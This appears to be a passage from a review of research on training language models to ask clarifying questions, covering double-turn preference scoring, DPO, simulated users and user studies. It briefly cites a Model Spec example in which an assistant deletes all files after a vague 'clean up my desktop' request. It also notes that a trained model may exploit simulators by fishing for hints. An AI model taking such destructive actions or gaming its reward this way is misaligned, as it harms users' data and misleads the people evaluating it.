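All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models working as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, sometimes ask much more. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 sessions of office work at a simulated company. The tasks were missing details, and the models had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's 50%, by which time they could already have wasted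 a lot of work on a wrong assumption.

The wide spread suggests that a general bias in preference labels isn't the whole explanation. Developers' other choices probably matter, and having a tool made for asking may encourage models to ask. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 software projects with incomplete requirements. But it gives every agent a clarification stage, so it measures how well they clarify, not whether they would stop to ask on their own.

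### When another response may be better

A low rate of asking isn't necessarily a fault. A model could answer "Assuming you mean soccer, ..." and let the user correct it, which adds one clause to the response if the guess is right. If this or a multi-answer response serves users better than a clarifying question, it is correct for a judge to score it higher.

OpenAI's written guidance allows all of these. In early 2025 its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, had a guideline headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) applied the idea to actions. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions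 about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, under the new version a model should address all the possible meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue.

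Covering all the bases sounds much like a multi-answer response, so the new guidance is consistent with the judge's scores. Neither supports silently picking one reading. OpenAI also says its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), so the document is weak evidence of what those models do.

Users don't seem to mind a few good questions. In the experiment in *Is That Clear?*, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. That group was more satisfied (5.3 out of 7, against 4.9), felt better understood and generally didn't find answering much extra effort. They also asked less often for changes based on personal preference (11% of the time, against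 19%).

These people rated the assistant after seeing its answers, so annotators could still mark down a question when they see it without the answer that follows. No group in the study received a stated assumption or a multi-answer response, so the study can't show that users would choose a question over either.

The same experiment found a drawback to being asked. Some responses broke one of the user's stated requirements. For example, a lock would take two weeks to install when the user needed it within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty responses unchanged, against 39% for the others, and spent less time reviewing them. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered, where the response followed their stated preference but still broke a requirement. A satisfied user's preference label at the end of such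 a conversation could therefore reward the model for asking the question without penalizing the error in its answer.

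## Training a model to ask by looking at the next turns

Annotators may undervalue clarifying questions because they judge them too early. Zhang and colleagues propose that people instead judge a response after the user has replied and the model has answered. They call the resulting label a double-turn preference. In their experiments, however, simulated users did all the labeling.

### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

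The method starts from a model that can already ask clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 factual questions, each with several possible answers. For each factual question, GPT-4 wrote a clarifying question to tell the answers apart and the reply that would point to each answer. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 8,000 of these clarifying questions. Half of the answer lists came from AmbigQA's annotators, and the other half were Llama 2's predictions.

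The preference labels come from about 65,000 other questions in NQ-Open. For each one:

1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions, and a model trained to answer directly adds one direct answer.
2. A user simulator, which is a language model playing the user, replies to each clarifying question once for every answer that annotators recorded. It can see which answer its user wants.
3. Another model reads the original question, the clarifying question and the reply, and gives a final answer.
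4. Each candidate's score is the share of simulated users who get the answer they want.
5. The candidate with the higher score is preferred, and a tie between a clarifying question and the direct answer goes to the direct answer.

Suppose a question has four recorded answers, and so four simulated users. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for three of them scores 0.75. The direct answer can match only one of the four, so it scores 0.25 at best and loses. If a question has one recorded answer and the model finds it with or without asking, both candidates score 1 and the direct answer wins the tie. The direct answer also wins if both score 0, which discourages the model from asking when it couldn't use the reply.

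In one real case, a test question asked how many Starbucks there are around the world, and a trained model asked which date the user had in mind. The simulated users wanted the figures for 2004, 2016, 2017 and 2018. The model got two of the four right, which would score 0.5.

Pairs of candidates with different ranks then become training pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes this loss:

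L = −log σ( β log [π(p|h) / π₀(p|h)] − β log [π(r|h) / π₀(r|h)] )

This is the DPO formula given earlier with a minus sign in front. As before, p is the preferred response and r is the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues print the loss without the minus sign, but minimizing that version would favor the rejected response.

Before training, the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of p and halves that of r. The term inside σ is then 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5) = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. The later turns affect training only by determining which response is p.

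### How it compares with single-turn scoring

Zhang and colleagues trained three base models and tested them on AmbigQA, with GPT-4 playing the user. They measured answer F1, which combines precision P (the share of the system's answers that are right) with recall R (the share of the recorded answers that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A system that gives one of four recorded answers and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. A system that asks gives a separate answer to each simulated user, and an answer counts only if it is right for that user. Three right answers for four users give an F1 of 0.75. The results over all test questions, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

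| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, look-ahead likelihood | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn matching | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last three methods all start from the fine-tuned model and rank six candidate clarifying questions per request. The single-turn reward model, Starling, scores each question without using any reply. The likelihood method adds the reply that follows and measures how probable the right answer then becomes. Double-turn matching checks whether the model gives that answer.

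Matching did best with all three base models, beating Starling by 4.4 to 5.6 points. With Llama 3, training on Starling's scores was slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. The likelihood method, which also looks ahead, nearly tied with matching on Llama 3 but fell below Starling on Llama 2.

The comparison is weaker evidence against single-turn labels than it looks. Starling was trained on general chat responses, while the matching score uses the recorded answers to the training questions, so the two methods differ in more than the turn at which they score a response. Every candidate was also a clarifying question, so the results show which score picks better questions but not whether single-turn labels make models answer when they should ask.

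The source of the fine-tuning examples also mattered, at least for Llama 2. Its F1 was 25.9 with examples based only on annotators' answers, 28.3 with examples based only on its own guesses, and 32.8 with both. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the questions that are ambiguous to a model often differ from those that are ambiguous to people. The differences were smaller for Llama 3 and Gemma, perhaps because their examples used Llama 2's guesses rather than their own.

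### Letting the model choose whether to ask

A chatbot that always asks would be tiresome, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that can either ask or answer, with the direct answer as a seventh candidate. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time, averaged 1.56 model turns per conversation, and had an F1 of 24.3. Choosing at random when to ask, at the same overall rate, gave an F1 of 23.4.

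Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model answered directly when a question was unambiguous and it could answer correctly. Its decisions were right 61.9% of the time, against 55.4% for random choice. A separate classifier, trained on ambiguity labels, agreed with AmbigQA's labels more often than the model did (59.0% against 53.7%), but using it to decide when to ask gave a slightly lower F1 of 23.9. They explain that their model avoids asking about ambiguous questions when it couldn't use the reply.

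An F1 of 24.3 is still much closer to direct answering (21.1) than to always asking (32.8). Sending a random 56% of questions to the model that always asks and the rest to the one that always answers should give an average F1 of about 0.56 × 32.8 + 0.44 × 21.1 = 27.7, which is higher than the score of the single model trained to do both. Random assignment also comes out ahead for Llama 3 and Gemma. Training one model to do both seems to have made its questions or its answers worse, and this is probably a bigger problem than poor decisions about when to ask.

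### What else could explain the gains

Asking helped at least as much on questions labeled unambiguous in AmbigQA as on ambiguous ones. With Llama 2, double-turn matching raised F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 on unambiguous questions and from 16.8 to 28.2 on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that asking helps even when the meaning is clear, but their examples suggest a less favorable explanation.

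One test question was who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014. The model's clarifying question, "Which individual or organization won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014?", just repeated the question. The simulated user replied, "The individuals who won". The plural revealed that there was more than one winner, and the model named both Kailash Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai, while the direct answer had named only Satyarthi. Another question was how many islands Micronesia has. After the simulated user mentioned "islands and islets", the model changed its answer from 600 to the expected "607 islands and islet". Real users who don't know the answer couldn't give such hints.

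Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if it contained the answer. They also used a small fine-tuned simulator in training and GPT-4 in testing, so that the models would not adapt to one simulator. But the small simulator was trained on replies that GPT-4 wrote, and the filter catches only replies that contain the exact answer. Training may even have encouraged the model to ask for hints, because most of NQ-Open's training questions have only one distinct answer and so had a single simulated user. For those, the score rewarded any clarifying question that led to the right answer, regardless of how it did so.

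Other examples look like real clarification. For "When did the queen became queen of england?", the model asked which queen, and a real user could easily answer "Queen Victoria". Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of the gain comes from each kind of exchange.

The researchers also used a separate model to write the final answers, so that differences in F1 would reflect only the questions. When they merged the two models by averaging their weights, F1 fell from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2 and from 36.5 to 34.6 for Llama 3. The lower scores are probably a better guide to how a chatbot would perform, since it normally both asks and answers, and they are still well above the scores for direct answering.

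Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they allowed only one round of clarification. They say the method could extend to other tasks that have expected outputs from several annotators and a suitable way to score them, which open-ended requests mostly lack.

### Learning to use the reply

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had already used later turns to train a model on more open-ended requests. The researchers paired everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with invented users who each had a background and tastes. GPT-4, which could see the user's profile, wrote an ideal response to each request. A small model, Mistral 7B, then held ten simulated conversations per request without seeing the profile. The researchers kept the conversation that made GPT-4's response most likely and trained Mistral on that conversation. Zhang and colleagues' likelihood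 method uses the same kind of score.

After two rounds of this training, the model gave better responses than the original model on 72% of tasks, according to a GPT-4 judge. When other models simulated the user, the best results were 65% and 62%, so some of the skill was specific to the simulator used in training.

Better questions accounted for only part of the improvement. When the original model wrote responses based on the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and then fell back to 50%. Training on questions alone made the results worse because the model lost the ability to answer, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on its own responses.

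Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap on questions about company finances. Before fine-tuning, two small models almost never asked for clarification. Afterward, they correctly asked on 68% and 71% of ambiguous turns. But even when they took the right action, their final answers on those turns were correct only 28% and 18% of the time. Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is now the main limitation. Their figures also include cases where the model asked about the wrong thing and the simulated user replied only that the question was irrelevant. Unlike a double-turn score, supervised fine-tuning doesn't directly penalize such questions.

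### Rewarding the conversation or the question

Later methods apply reinforcement learning to longer conversations. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, CollabLLM (2025), as optimizing simulated future conversations for task performance, efficiency and engagement.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded the clarifying questions themselves rather than the later outcome. An LLM judge scored each question on qualities such as relevance and specificity, and the model got a further reward for using the right format. On simulated travel and restaurant bookings, the success rate of a small Qwen model rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. DPO did about as well (45.7%) by learning from pairs of dialogues in which asking led to success and not asking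 led to failure.

This complicates the case for double-turn labels. A judge that never sees the reply can still train a model to ask useful questions if its instructions describe what a good question is. The trouble with ordinary preference labels may therefore be partly what annotators look for, not only how early they judge. But Acikgoz and colleagues built their training dialogues around ambiguities that required clarification, and they acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for needless questions, so their result is little evidence about when a model should refrain from asking.

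### Users who don't cooperate

The simulated users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave a helpful reply whenever they could. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on six types of simulated user, including ones who were vague, contradicted themselves or refused to clarify. Its scoring expects a model to keep asking a user who gives contradictory information but to answer one who refuses to say more. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right choice 97.4% of the time with contradictory users and 14.5% with refusing ones. A small Qwen 2.5 model showed the opposite pattern, with 42.4% for contradictory users and 72.9% for refusing ones. These results look more like a fixed tendency to ask or answer than a response to the user. INTENT-SIM, Zhang and Choi's earlier method for deciding when to ask, didn't reliably help. It lowered one small model's average accuracy from 71.2%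 to 61.6% and raised another's from 57.9% to 59.5%.

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training agents with less informative users did not help them complete more bookings when users left things out. They tested agents that handle bookings and customer service, blanking out each sentence of the simulated user's replies with a probability of 40%. This lowered the booking success rate of an agent trained on complete replies from 85.5% to 74.6%. An agent trained on blanked-out replies did no better under the same conditions, at 74.8%. Warning agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap, but had almost no effect on success.

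Bao and colleagues had more success with STAGPO. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Training uses these notes to find turns in different attempts where the agent was in the same situation, and gives more credit to the turns that led to better results. This raised success on bookings with blanked-out replies to 81.5%. However, the agent saw a marker wherever a sentence was missing, which it wouldn't see when a real user forgets to mention something.

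### A test with real users

Pranav M R and colleagues have the best evidence so far that training on simulated conversations carries over to people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid up to 15 details from each. An assistant based on Qwen3-8B had to recover those details by questioning a simulated user, and its reward was the share it recovered. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, the share barely changed (14.8% before training, 13.6% after), so the gain came from the conversation rather than better guessing.

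In the study with real users, 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered questions for as long as they wanted. The trained assistant's final images gained about twice as much similarity to the photograph as the original model's (0.0160 against 0.0085 in cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match). People using the trained assistant answered fewer questions, 2.81 per round instead of 4.90, and finished sooner, in about 440 seconds instead of 534. However, they read and wrote more, because the questions and answers were longer.

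These participants had an unusual advantage because they knew exactly what they wanted and had the photograph in front of them. The researchers measured similarity to the photograph, not satisfaction. The assistant also kept asking until the participant stopped it, so the study tested only its choice of questions. In the simulations, when the trained assistant could decide when to stop, it usually asked too little and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. Training with harder simulated users, in this case impatient ones, brought no clear benefit, as in Bao and colleagues' experiments.

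Simulated users could also become more realistic. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator called UserLM-2.0 on logs of real chats. They rewarded it for conveying the whole task and for evading a detector that they kept retraining to recognize simulated users. They counted a conversation as valid if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and evaded at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol prompted to act as a user, and 80.2% for real conversations.

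Real users revealed about 56% of their task in the first message, while two of the prompted models revealed 70% to 77%. An assistant trained with a simulator that reveals more at the start gets less practice at finding out what a user has left unsaid. Gul and colleagues measured how realistic the simulated conversations were, so it is still unclear whether training with UserLM-2.0 would make an assistant better at asking.
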